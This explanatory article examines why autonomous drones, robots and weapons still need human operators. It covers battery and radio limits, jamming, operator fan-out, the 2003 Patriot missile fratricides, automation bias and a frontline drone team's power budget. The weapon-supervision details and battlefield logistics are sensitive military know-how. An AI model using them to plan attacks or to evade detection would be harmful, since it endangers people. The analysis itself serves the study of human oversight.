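# Why deployed autonomous machines still have human operators: the limits of power, communications and reliability

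## What operators do, and what limits a machine in the field

Autonomous machines are vehicles, robots and weapons that can do some of their work without a person steering them. A survey drone flies a route that someone drew on a map, a robotaxi drives through traffic with nobody at the wheel, and an air-defence battery can pick out an incoming missile and fire at it. Almost all of these machines still have human staff. Some staff drive or fly the machine over a radio link (teleoperation). Others respond when a self-driving machine sends a request for advice or permission (remote assistance). Others approve single actions, watch for trouble with a stop button in reach, change batteries, or retrieve machines that break down.

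Autonomous machines sometimes need human operators because batteries run down, communication links fail and software encounters situations it cannot handle. In other cases the machine could work without an operator, but people have decided on legal, moral or commercial grounds that a person should take part. The usual terms for human involvement don't clearly distinguish these two reasons.

### In, on and out of the loop

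A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete an action until a person acts or approves. A human is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or correct it. A human is *out of the loop*, and the machine is fully autonomous, when the machine, once activated, completes the action with no person able or expected to intervene.

These labels fit individual actions much better than whole machines. During a single flight by an armed drone, the autopilot adjusts the rotors many times a second to keep the aircraft level, too fast for anyone to veto a correction, so for that function the human is out of the loop. The drone follows a planned route that the operator can redraw on a map, so for navigation the operator is on the loop. Over the search area, software marks shapes that may be vehicles, but nothing more happens until the operator picks one,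 so for choosing a target the operator is in the loop. The operator must then give a separate command to fire. If the drone is itself the weapon, software may steer it over the last stretch (terminal guidance) after the radio link has gone. Nobody can then call it off, so for those seconds the human is out of the loop, even though a person chose the target.

There is no single answer to whether that drone is autonomous. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used a simulator with a similar division of labour. Four drones flew preset routes on their own and assessed the damage after a strike if someone had scheduled it. The operator replanned around unexpected events and armed and fired the weapons manually.

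*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by what happens if they do nothing. If no output can appear, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop. If the output appears anyway, but the person could have blocked or changed it, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. The paper points to a well-known scale of automation on which the computer acts at level 5 once a human approves, and at level 6 unless a human vetoes in time. These levels are adjacent on the scale, but there is a causal break between them because at level 6 the computer acts even if the human does nothing.

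Baum and Laux's example is a car that gives a person three different roles: it needs confirmation before it changes lanes, picks its route unless someone overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. They would still count a person who sets the braking sensitivity beforehand as on the loop, in an "anticipatory" way. That stretches the ordinary meaning of the term, because a person who set the sensitivity last month cannot stop the car from braking now.

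The causal test also clears up some confusion about how to classify weapons. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classifies a self-aiming rifle as an on-the-loop weapon, though the rifle times its own shot but will not work until a human selects the target. By Baum and Laux's test, the human is a gate for target selection and is therefore in the loop; the machine controls only the timing. The entry's sentry gun, which fires at anything moving in an area, is harder to classify because a commander who can switch it off might count as on the loop. *Warfare* treats the gun as out of the loop because it selects and engages targets by itself and humans are so poor at keeping up with it. That seems right wherever the gun fires before anyone could reach the switch.

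Requiring a person to approve each action is often no safer than giving a supervisor a veto. Someone who clicks "approve" on every suggestion without judging it protects nobody, even though the machine cannot act without them. According to Baum and Laux, an overseer needs preparation and a real chance to monitor and step in, so a well-placed supervisor with a veto may give more protection than an approver who accepts everything. Tedium and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, both make unthinking approval more likely. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who spent three months reviewing an AI teaching assistant's conversations. The tutors disliked the repetitiveness and could not tell whether their corrections changed anything. Reviewing chat logs is very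 different from operating a weapon, but any job that consists of approving nearly identical outputs risks the same boredom.

### The energy budget

Endurance is how long a machine can work before it needs recharging or refuelling. For a battery-powered machine:

endurance = usable battery energy / (propulsion power + computing power + radio power + payload power)

Dividing a battery's capacity in watt-hours by the machine's power draw in watts gives its running time in hours. *UAVs over mmWave/THz Cellular MEC Networks* (2022) models a drone's consumption with the first three terms of the power sum. The payload term covers cameras and any other onboard equipment that draws current.

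Propulsion uses far more power than anything else on a machine that hovers. *ORCHID* (2026) reports that it often takes hundreds of watts, while the radio transmitter takes milliwatts. Onboard computing also took little power in the measurements reported in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* (2026). On a palm-sized drone, the four motors took 7.3 W, about 95% of the total. The basic electronics took 0.277 W, and the board that ran the navigation network, including the camera, never took more than 1.64% of the total.

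Bigger computers use more of a drone's power, partly because the drone has to lift them. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) compares four computers on a mid-sized quadcopter. Computing directly took between 3% and 24% of the power. The drone drew 521 W with the lightest computer and 770 W with the heaviest, so on the same battery the heavier version would fly for about a third less time. The processors' rated draws account for only 150 W of the difference. The rest comes from the rotors, which had to lift almost a kilogram of extra circuit board and heat sink. The heaviest option was a desktop-class chip, though, which few designers would fly now. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026), for example, tests a current onboard computer at settings from 10 to 40 W.

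More computing can even save energy, because a drone that reacts faster can safely fly faster. *The Role of Compute* gives the highest speed at which a drone can still stop short of an obstacle:

v = a × (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

where t is the response time, d the distance to the obstacle and a the hardest possible braking. For the simulated quadcopter the limit falls from 8.83 metres a second with instant response to 1.57 with a response time of four seconds. A slow drone pays for lift over a longer flight. On a simulated one-kilometre delivery the most economical of the four computers was a middling one, at 407 kJ against 623 kJ for the heaviest.

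Processing time can keep good software off a drone, though electricity usually doesn't. A small vehicle detector in the *Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection* handled about 44 images a second on the 10 W setting. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) measures a far more demanding program, a vision-language model, which takes in images and answers in words. Run on the drone, it needed 26 J and 2.76 seconds per request. Rotors drawing 500 W use 26 J in about a twentieth of a second, so the energy hardly matters. But a drone flying at 10 metres a second covers about 28 metres before the answer arrives. Running the model on a remote server cut the processing time to about 0.72 seconds and used less of the drone's battery, but it requires a working radio link.

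*Towards a Sustainable Internet-of-Underwater-Things based on AUVs, SWIPT, and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) divides a submersible's power consumption into propulsion and "hotel load", which is everything else aboard. Drag grows with the square of speed, so propulsion power grows with the cube, and a craft that halves its speed needs about an eighth of the propulsion power. A submersible can therefore make its battery last longer by slowing down, until its sensors and computers use most of the power. A hovering drone can't save power this way because it needs power for lift even when it stands still.

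A machine's energy budget affects staffing mostly because somebody has to swap or charge the batteries and send the machine out again. A docking station could also do this where it can stand safely and has a power supply.

### The communications budget

An operator at a distance needs a link, and links fall short in range, bandwidth and delay even when nobody attacks them.

Range is the greatest distance at which the receiver can still pick the signal out of the background noise. A radio signal weakens as it spreads, and hills, buildings and the curve of the Earth block it. A relay drone or a satellite extends the range, but adds delay and one more thing that can fail.

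Bandwidth is the amount of data a link carries each second. Steering commands need very little, but live video commonly needs a million bits a second or more. Bandwidth is most limited underwater. According to *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), radio and light reach only tens of metres through seawater, while sound travels tens of kilometres but carries only 1,000 to 10,000 bits a second. That is at most a hundredth of what a modest video stream needs, so an operator cannot control a distant submersible by live video over an acoustic link.

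Delay is the time between an event at the machine and the operator's view of it, plus the time the operator's command takes to reach the machine. People can adapt to a short delay, but their ability to cope drops quite suddenly as it grows. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people drove a mobile robot remotely, and both speed and accuracy first got significantly worse between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Beyond about 400 milliseconds, the drivers slowed no further, but their errors kept growing. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports a sharper drop. Across 180 simulated runs, lane-keeping held up below 150 milliseconds of one-way video delay and collapsed by 225. Those runs used a software controller and a constant delay, so the figures don't transfer directly to a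 human driver on a patchy mobile network. The stopping-distance formula also applies, because the machine travels just as far during a delay caused by a slow link as during one caused by a slow processor. One remedy is to have the machine steer itself and leave the person decisions that can wait a few seconds, which is how remote assistance works.

A jammer deliberately transmits enough power on the right frequencies to drown out the wanted signal at the receiver. *Agent-Based Anti-Jamming Techniques for UAV Communications in Adversarial Environments* (2025) lists control links, data links and navigation signals among the targets. Losing the control link stops new commands from reaching the drone, and losing the video leaves the operator unable to see through its camera. If only satellite navigation is lost, the operator stays in contact with the drone, but it may be unable to determine its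 position. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) reports that most commercial small drones either navigate by GPS alone or lack motion sensors good enough to navigate through a long outage. Spoofing is subtler than jamming and uses false signals to make the receiver compute a wrong position.

People decide in advance whether a machine will land, circle, fly home or continue its task if its link drops. It needs to know its position to fly home, so a jammer that blocks both the control link and satellite navigation removes the obvious safe option. Jamming has little effect only on machines that can see, navigate and decide on their own, and weapons with those abilities are the ones many people least want to build.

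### The attention budget

An operator's attention is also limited. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. They used fan-out, the number of machines one operator can handle at once, to measure how much attention each robot demands. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define neglect time as how long an operator can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to return it to peak performance.

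fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the operator can serve while the first runs alone, and the "+ 1" adds the first robot. If three interactions fit into one neglect time, the operator can manage four robots, provided they are identical and independent.

*FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising fleets of inspection drones, supplies realistic numbers. Each drone needed a person about every 263 seconds, to relaunch it after charging, to replan its route, or to fly it by hand after a collision warning or a loss of GPS. Manual flying took about 38 seconds, including 5 for the pilot to grasp the situation. Suppose every interaction took that long, and read the 263 seconds as neglect time. Then 263 / 38 + 1 comes to about 7.9, so seven drones. (*FleetScape* itself uses a variant without the "+ 1" and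 a weighted average of interaction times.)

Seven is too many. Each drone takes 38 seconds out of every 301, so seven keep the operator busy 88% of the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell markedly above 70%. Five drones stay under that line. Worse, the sum assumes that the drones take turns. If two need help in the same moment, one waits 38 seconds; if three do, the last waits 76, perhaps while drifting towards a wall. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the bottom of the fraction:

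fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of 38 seconds, the seven drones become four.

When Cummings and Mitchell added waiting times to the model, the number of drones it predicted one operator could control dropped by up to 67%. The main cause of waiting, ahead of queues, was operators not noticing that a drone needed them. This alone cut capacity by 36% even in a highly automated mode, where queues should have been shorter. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that the two most common fan-out models both overestimate how many robots one operator can manage, and attributed this to operators misjudging what a robot can do alone. The robot's actual ability sets the maximum, but the operator acts on a guess about that ability, and the less accurate the guess, the fewer robots the operator manages.

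Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, disagrees and calls fan-out a lower bound on the largest possible team, because when task lengths vary, a good schedule can fit another robot into the gaps. This is plausible as scheduling theory, but the factors Mau reports are the spread of neglect and interaction times and the order in which the operator takes the tasks. They don't include the operator failing to look at a robot. For machines that come to harm while they wait, it's safer to treat fan-out as an upper limit on team size.

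### Why rare failures still need staff

For staffing purposes, reliability is measured by how often a machine meets a situation it cannot handle, per hour or per kilometre. A fleet's rate is the rate for one machine multiplied by the number of machines, so a large fleet can still need operators even if each machine rarely needs help.

Suppose a vehicle needs help once in 100 hours and each case takes six minutes. With one vehicle, the operator is idle almost all the time. With 1,000 vehicles, there are ten cases an hour, enough to keep one person working without a break. Keeping each operator busy less than 70% of the time requires a second operator. If requests arrive at random, two or more will arrive in about 26% of six-minute periods. A tenfold improvement in the software would cut the work to six minutes an hour, but someone would still have to be on shift around the clock. If the company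 then bought ten times as many vehicles, the workload would return to its original level.

*Reverse to Advance* (2026) does a similar calculation for robots learning to handle objects. It projects from one robot's record on four tasks that ten robots would keep a shared operator busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time. The paper warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. It proposes pausing the robot in trouble while the others continue, which is fine for an arm above a table, but a car that pauses on a level crossing could be hit by a train.

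Operators who wait for alerts will miss failures that don't trigger one. For example, the software may mistake a tractor for a tank with high confidence and carry on. To catch such an error, a person has to check the decision before it takes effect, either by approving each action or by having a veto and enough time to use it. This takes a lot of staff time because the person must review the correct decisions as well as the wrong ones. Nobody would do this for a sorting robot. But if a weapon makes 100 targeting decisions a day, an error rate of one in 10,000 means a wrong target about every 100 days, and the error can't be undone afterward.

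### Reasons that better engineering would remove, and reasons it would not

Faas and colleagues divide the reasons for human oversight into practical, legal and ethical ones. The practical reasons come from limited power and communications and from the machine's failure rate. Someone must recharge the machine, take over when it gets stuck, or catch its mistakes. These reasons weaken as the engineering improves, and they differ from one function to the next. Cost is a reason to remove operators, because they draw wages, but also a reason to keep them, because accidents are expensive.

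Legal and moral reasons for keeping a human operator don't weaken in the same way as machines improve. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, even if a particular system stops making mistakes. According to *Warfare*, the laws of war require an attack to be necessary and proportionate and to distinguish combatants from civilians. Whether a machine can meet those tests depends partly on engineering, but engineering can't settle who answers for an unlawful killing, because a machine has no guilty mind for criminal law to punish. Some people also hold that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is.

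In an emergency that lasts half a second, a person is of no practical use as a live check, but a law or a moral principle may still call for one. Faas and colleagues warn that this can leave overseers responsible for outcomes they could not effectively influence.

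## Patriot missile batteries in 2003: supervising a weapon that decides in seconds

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down one British and one American aircraft, killing three airmen, and the pilot of another American aircraft fired on a Patriot radar. These accidents happened because the software misidentified aircraft and the crews supervising it could do little in the time they had. Short endurance and lost control links played no part, since the crews had plenty of power and sat close to their equipment. Each crew also supervised a single battery instead of a fleet.

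### How a battery detects, classifies and fires

A Patriot radar scans the sky and tracks the objects it detects. A computer compares each object's flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for different threats. These threats include tactical ballistic missiles, which follow a high arc towards a target on the ground, and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions and so threaten the Patriot crew itself.

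The battery also sends out a radio challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft carries a transponder that should answer with the right code. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. An answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken.

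The crew's next step depends on the operating mode. Hawley, who had worked on the system for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist for the US Army, describes two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the battery will not fire until an operator authorises it, so the human is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the human is on the loop. Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode, but in automatic mode they have few ways to influence an engagement other than halting it.

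Patriot's designers took the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear attack would have been hostile. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly, and Hawley found in early studies that its software was too "brittle" for that setting, meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriots faced Iraqi Scud missiles that came in too fast for a person to manage each step. According to Hawley, the Army came out of the war confident in automatic mode and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

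### The three incidents

The first shootdown happened at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. A Royal Air Force Tornado with two men aboard was returning to its base in Kuwait, the second aircraft of a pair. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at it. The crew challenged the track by IFF (identification friend or foe) and got no answer. It had about one minute to decide, and it fired. The missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet as the aircraft began its descent.

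The board found that several faults contributed to the engagement. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending to land could meet them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had also failed, most likely because it lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The crew had checked the switches and did not know anything was wrong. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. Mode 1 might have offered a second chance, but nobody had loaded its codes into the battery.

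The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could control their own weapon but couldn't see what was happening in the wider airspace. The board considered that with a better picture they would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose transponder wasn't working.

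The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command also concluded that the crew had not broken the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). However, the British board found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

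On 25 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot responded by firing a missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, reported that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Accounts of the damage differ. *Machine Failing* (2024), a history of software in military accidents, reports that the pilot destroyed the battery, while Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, describes a shot at the radar that injured nobody. Patriot radars had been locking on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them. The pilot's mistake matters to arguments for manual control because it shows that a person deciding whether to fire can also mistake a friend for an enemy.

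By then commanders had ordered the batteries to put their launchers on standby, because after the loss of the Tornado they wanted a second check before any launch. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In effect, firing now required human approval, although the system had been designed to fire unless a person vetoed it.

The new arrangement failed on 2 April. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. According to *Machine Failing*, such "ghost tracks" could appear when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. As Hawley tells it, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic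 mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that switches on its own seeker near the end of its flight. There was no ballistic missile for the seeker to detect, and the interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, responded by forbidding them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get it. In Hawley's view, the order therefore removed Patriot from combat, though luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

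### A good record and a bad bet

The Defense Science Board found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles threatening the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged. The board estimated that the roughly 60 deployed Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

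Suppose there were two million such observations, and that the software turned a friendly aircraft into a threat once in a million. An operator would never see a more reliable machine, and it would still produce two false threats. Set those beside nine real missiles and two of every eleven threats are friendly. That is roughly what happened: two of eleven engagements, or 18%, a rate that the Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. (*Machine Failing* counts three incidents in twelve engagements, which seems to include the F-16, at which no Patriot fired.)

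An operator therefore needs to know both how often the software misreads an aircraft and how likely a threat on the screen is to be real. The software very rarely misreads an aircraft, but where enemies are scarce, a threat on the screen can be much less likely to be real than that accuracy suggests. Crews trained to trust the system had plenty of evidence of its accuracy but almost none about how often the threats it displayed were real.

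### Why people supervise automation badly

In 2004 Michael Vane, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn on the question, reading documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the underlying problem to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about what is going on. The operator is then poorly prepared to take over when the machine fails. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, call a version of this a Catch-22.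 Designers automate a task because they think a computer does it better than a person, then ask a person to notice when the computer is wrong.

Staying alert is hard even when the task is easy. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, showed this in 1948 in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search*. His volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. It did so twelve times each half-hour. They missed about one jump in six during the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Most of the decline came early, so the length of a shift is only part of the problem. Patriot crews had far less to respond to than Mackworth's volunteers, with nine missiles in a month, or fewer than one for every six units.

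Automation bias is a separate problem, and it can affect people who are fully alert. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, and half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid did not report an event, students using it caught the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the gauges, students followed it about 65% of the time.

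The second result looks much like the Tornado case. The large difference is that the students had accurate gauges and could have caught the error by reading them. The Patriot crew did check, by sending an IFF challenge, and got no reply, which was consistent with the computer's identification. Automation bias can explain why nobody waited, but it can't explain the error itself, because the crew had no second source of information good enough to expose it.

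Long-term supervision also reduces *situation awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. People then perform worse when they have to take over, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, had people choose routes with the help of an expert system and then made the system fail. People who had left the choice to the computer took longer to decide on their own and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mostly to the switch from doing the task to watching it. A Patriot crew has to rebuild its understanding in the same minute that it has to decide.

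Skills fade for the same reason. Hawley compares Patriot crews with airline pilots who lose proficiency by relying on automated flight controls. Simulators help only partly, because routine exercises seldom include the extreme situations that need an expert. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), written for Army commanders and designers, adds that supervising is a different job from operating and needs its own displays and training. An automated weapon can need more skilled people than a manual one, even though they do less from minute to minute.

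Operators can also be under pressure from the number of approvals they must give, rather than from an incoming missile. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence officers said marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the military's own rules.

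If the officers' account is right, a person was in the loop for every strike but did very little. The Patriot crew had a minute because a real anti-radiation missile would have arrived that fast, whereas an army that allows 20 seconds for a name on a list faces no such deadline and could allow an hour. Mitchell and colleagues describe a milder problem among people who use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying close attention to what they approve.

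### Would a better crew have helped?

Some people have concluded that the operators mattered little, because the causes of the 2003 accidents were built into Patriot long before. Others have drawn the opposite lesson, that the operators needed more training, better displays and more authority.

According to *Machine Failing*, Patriot's software was developed through a "waterfall" process, in which designers fix the requirements at the start and users first test the product near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in the crews' training. Identification friend or foe (IFF) had also performed badly in exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it properly. *Machine Failing* concludes that even experienced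 crews would have had too little time and information to override the system.

That seems too strong for the Tornado. According to the British board, the crew would probably have saved the aircraft simply by waiting. Waiting takes no great insight, but the crew must know that false alarms happen and have permission to hold fire. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming. The risk depended on whether Iraq had such missiles and was likely to use them, which a commander can judge better in advance than a crew can with a minute left.

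The F/A-18 shootdown suggests a different remedy, a display that made it obvious that any launcher brought to ready would fire at once. Better reading of radar tracks might also have helped. The battalion had a human approval step, but the tactical director gave the approval without realising it. More authority for the operator would have changed nothing, because the director could already cause or prevent the launch.

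The US and British inquiries differed on how well the crews were trained. The US Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and, as Hawley and colleagues report, called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a low standard. The British board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but criticised their course for covering generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and for neglecting false alarms. The training was therefore flawed in content as well as length. Hawley and colleagues cite estimates that expertise in a complex job takes 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice, and the lower figure is about two years of full-time work.

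By 2017 the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses, and instructors showed trainees how to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley reports that training was not much longer, that the Army still moved people on before they became proficient, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. The training the Army tried therefore had poor results, but these are little evidence about the much longer apprenticeship that Hawley wants, which the Army never adopted. Hawley is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this job, and he thinks it may be unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise such a system reliably.

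The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over each shot when many friendly aircraft are flying, but accepted that heavy missile attacks require a largely automatic system. Hawley agrees that a large salvo could overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. One compromise is to let the computer handle ballistic missiles and require approval for everything else, but this depends on the computer classifying targets correctly. The crew would have had to approve the shot at the Tornado, though with the same training and the same blank IFF reply, they might well have approved it. The rule would not have protected the F/A-18, because the computer had labelled the false track a ballistic missile.

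The more dependable fixes don't rely on the crew to catch the computer's mistakes. Tighter criteria would have kept the system from mistaking a landing Tornado for a missile. The Defense Science Board also wanted a working Mode 4 and safe corridors for returning aircraft, and better links between air-defence systems would give crews a second source of information. All of these need human judgement, but from designers and commanders who have days or months to think.

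### What an operator can still do

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* takes this wider view, in which designers, commanders and operators share control. It describes operators as guiding the weapon, observing it and terminating an engagement that is going wrong, but concedes that in some ways they have the least control of the three groups.

A Patriot crew guides the weapon mainly before an attack, by choosing the mode and the state of the launchers. This is the easiest of the three tasks to do well because there is time for it, provided everyone knows which mode the battery is in. A crew can observe only as well as its displays and links allow, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had inadequate training and communications. To help people who supervise AI agents stay attentive, Mitchell and colleagues suggest deliberate pauses at important steps,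 staff rotation, and training in the signs of fatigue. These measures could plausibly help weapon crews too, but the standby order of 2003 was a deliberate pause, and it failed because the person who ended it didn't know what would happen next.

Terminating an engagement is the hardest part of supervision. Patriot crews could abort a missile after launch, and the Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who had not done so before the F/A-18 was hit. The board believed that there had been enough evidence to stop the missile. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was hindsight, and he doubts that the launch crew even knew they had hit an aircraft. To abort in time, someone would have had to work out during the interceptor's flight that the ballistic missile on the screen did not exist.

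## The electricity a frontline drone team needs

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had plenty of electricity, a Ukrainian team flying small quadcopters near the front has to carry in or generate every watt-hour it uses. *Powering the Front* (Serowik and Szulczyk, 2026), a lessons-learned report for the US Army, reports that batteries drain quickly, the enemy can detect generators, and fuel convoys attract artillery and drones. Units use whatever mix of military and civilian equipment they can put together.

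Serowik and Szulczyk drafted the report with AI help, and its numbers need checking. It gives two different ranges for the power draw of a Starlink satellite terminal, and its daily total looks high for a team whose drones use small batteries. Manufacturers' specifications allow a separate estimate.

### A day of flying

Suppose the team flies a DJI Mavic 3 Enterprise, a 915 g folding quadcopter. Ukrainian units use Mavics widely for reconnaissance. According to DJI, the 77 Wh battery lasts 45 minutes at a steady 32 km/h in still air and 38 minutes in a hover, so the drone draws about 103 W in forward flight and 122 W hovering. DJI ran the battery down to zero in these tests. A team that did so would lose the aircraft, so suppose it lands after half an hour of hovering, having used about 61 Wh.

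Charging takes longer than flying. DJI's 100 W charging hub holds three batteries but charges them one at a time, and DJI gives a charging time of about 70 minutes per battery. Twelve half-hour flights would give the team six hours of observation but require up to 14 hours of charging. To keep a drone in the air without a break, the team would need four batteries and three hubs. A single hub could not sustain continuous flight, however fast the team swapped batteries, because it supplies 100 W and the drone uses 122 W to hover.

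Winter makes it harder to keep drones powered. The Mavic can fly at −10 °C, but its batteries charge only between 5 and 40 °C, so a team in a freezing dugout can drain its batteries and be unable to recharge them. Cold also reduces how much energy a battery delivers before its voltage drops too far. Defense One's *Chilling effects* (2025) reports that American soldiers in Germany had to cope with short-lived batteries and frozen propellers in early 2025.

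The drone uses only part of the electricity the team needs. The table below assumes twelve half-hour flights, a 15% loss in charging, and ground equipment that stays on all day.

| Use | Assumption | kWh per day |
|---|---|---|
| Drone batteries | 12 flights of 61 Wh | 0.86 |
| Drone controller | 12 W for 6 hours | 0.07 |
| Radios, laptop, lights | 50 W for 24 hours | 1.2 |
| Starlink Standard | 75–100 W for 24 hours | 1.8–2.4 |
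| Total with Starlink Standard | | 3.9–4.5 |
| Total with Starlink Mini instead | 25–40 W for 24 hours | 2.7–3.1 |

The 50 W for radios, laptop and lights is a guess. The Starlink figures come from the company's *Standard 4 Specifications* (2026) and *Mini X Specifications*, and the difference between the two models may explain why Serowik and Szulczyk give two ranges. New Zealand Civil Defence (2023) independently measured about 70 W for a standard Starlink and 110 W for the high-performance version, which supports the higher figure for the larger terminals.

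A standard terminal left on all day therefore uses two to three times as much electricity as the drone, which makes it harder to supply by hand. The twelve charged Mavic batteries needed for a day's flying weigh about 4 kg, so a soldier could carry them forward in a rucksack. The terminal would need the energy of another 23 to 31 such batteries.

### Fuel, heat and noise

Most of the rest has to come from a generator, a vehicle or a bigger battery. Honda's EU2200i, a 21 kg petrol generator, runs on a full tank for 3.2 hours at its rated load of 1,800 W and for 8.1 hours at a quarter of that load. The tank holds 3.6 litres, according to Honda's *Ultra-Quiet 2200i Companion* page, so each litre yields about 1.6 kWh at full load and 1 kWh at quarter load. At those rates, the team needs between 2.5 and 4.5 litres a day.

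The team could easily burn more fuel. Its average load is below 200 W, and a generator left running all day at such a low load may use ten litres to produce the same electricity. But a position that burned 20 litres a day at Honda's efficiencies would generate 20 kWh or more, at least four times what this team uses. The extra electricity would have to be going to other equipment, such as jammers, heaters or larger drones, or to other teams sharing the generator.

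A generator's heat and noise can also get the team killed by giving away its position. A litre of petrol releases roughly 9 kWh of heat, and only 1 to 1.6 kWh of that becomes electricity. At quarter load the Honda gives off about 3.5 kW of waste heat, as much as two or three electric room heaters. The thermal camera on one version of the Mavic can detect temperature differences of 0.05 °C, and the enemy flies similar drones. Honda rates the noise at 48 to 57 decibels and says this is quieter than a normal conversation, but it is more noticeable in a wood at night than on a building site.

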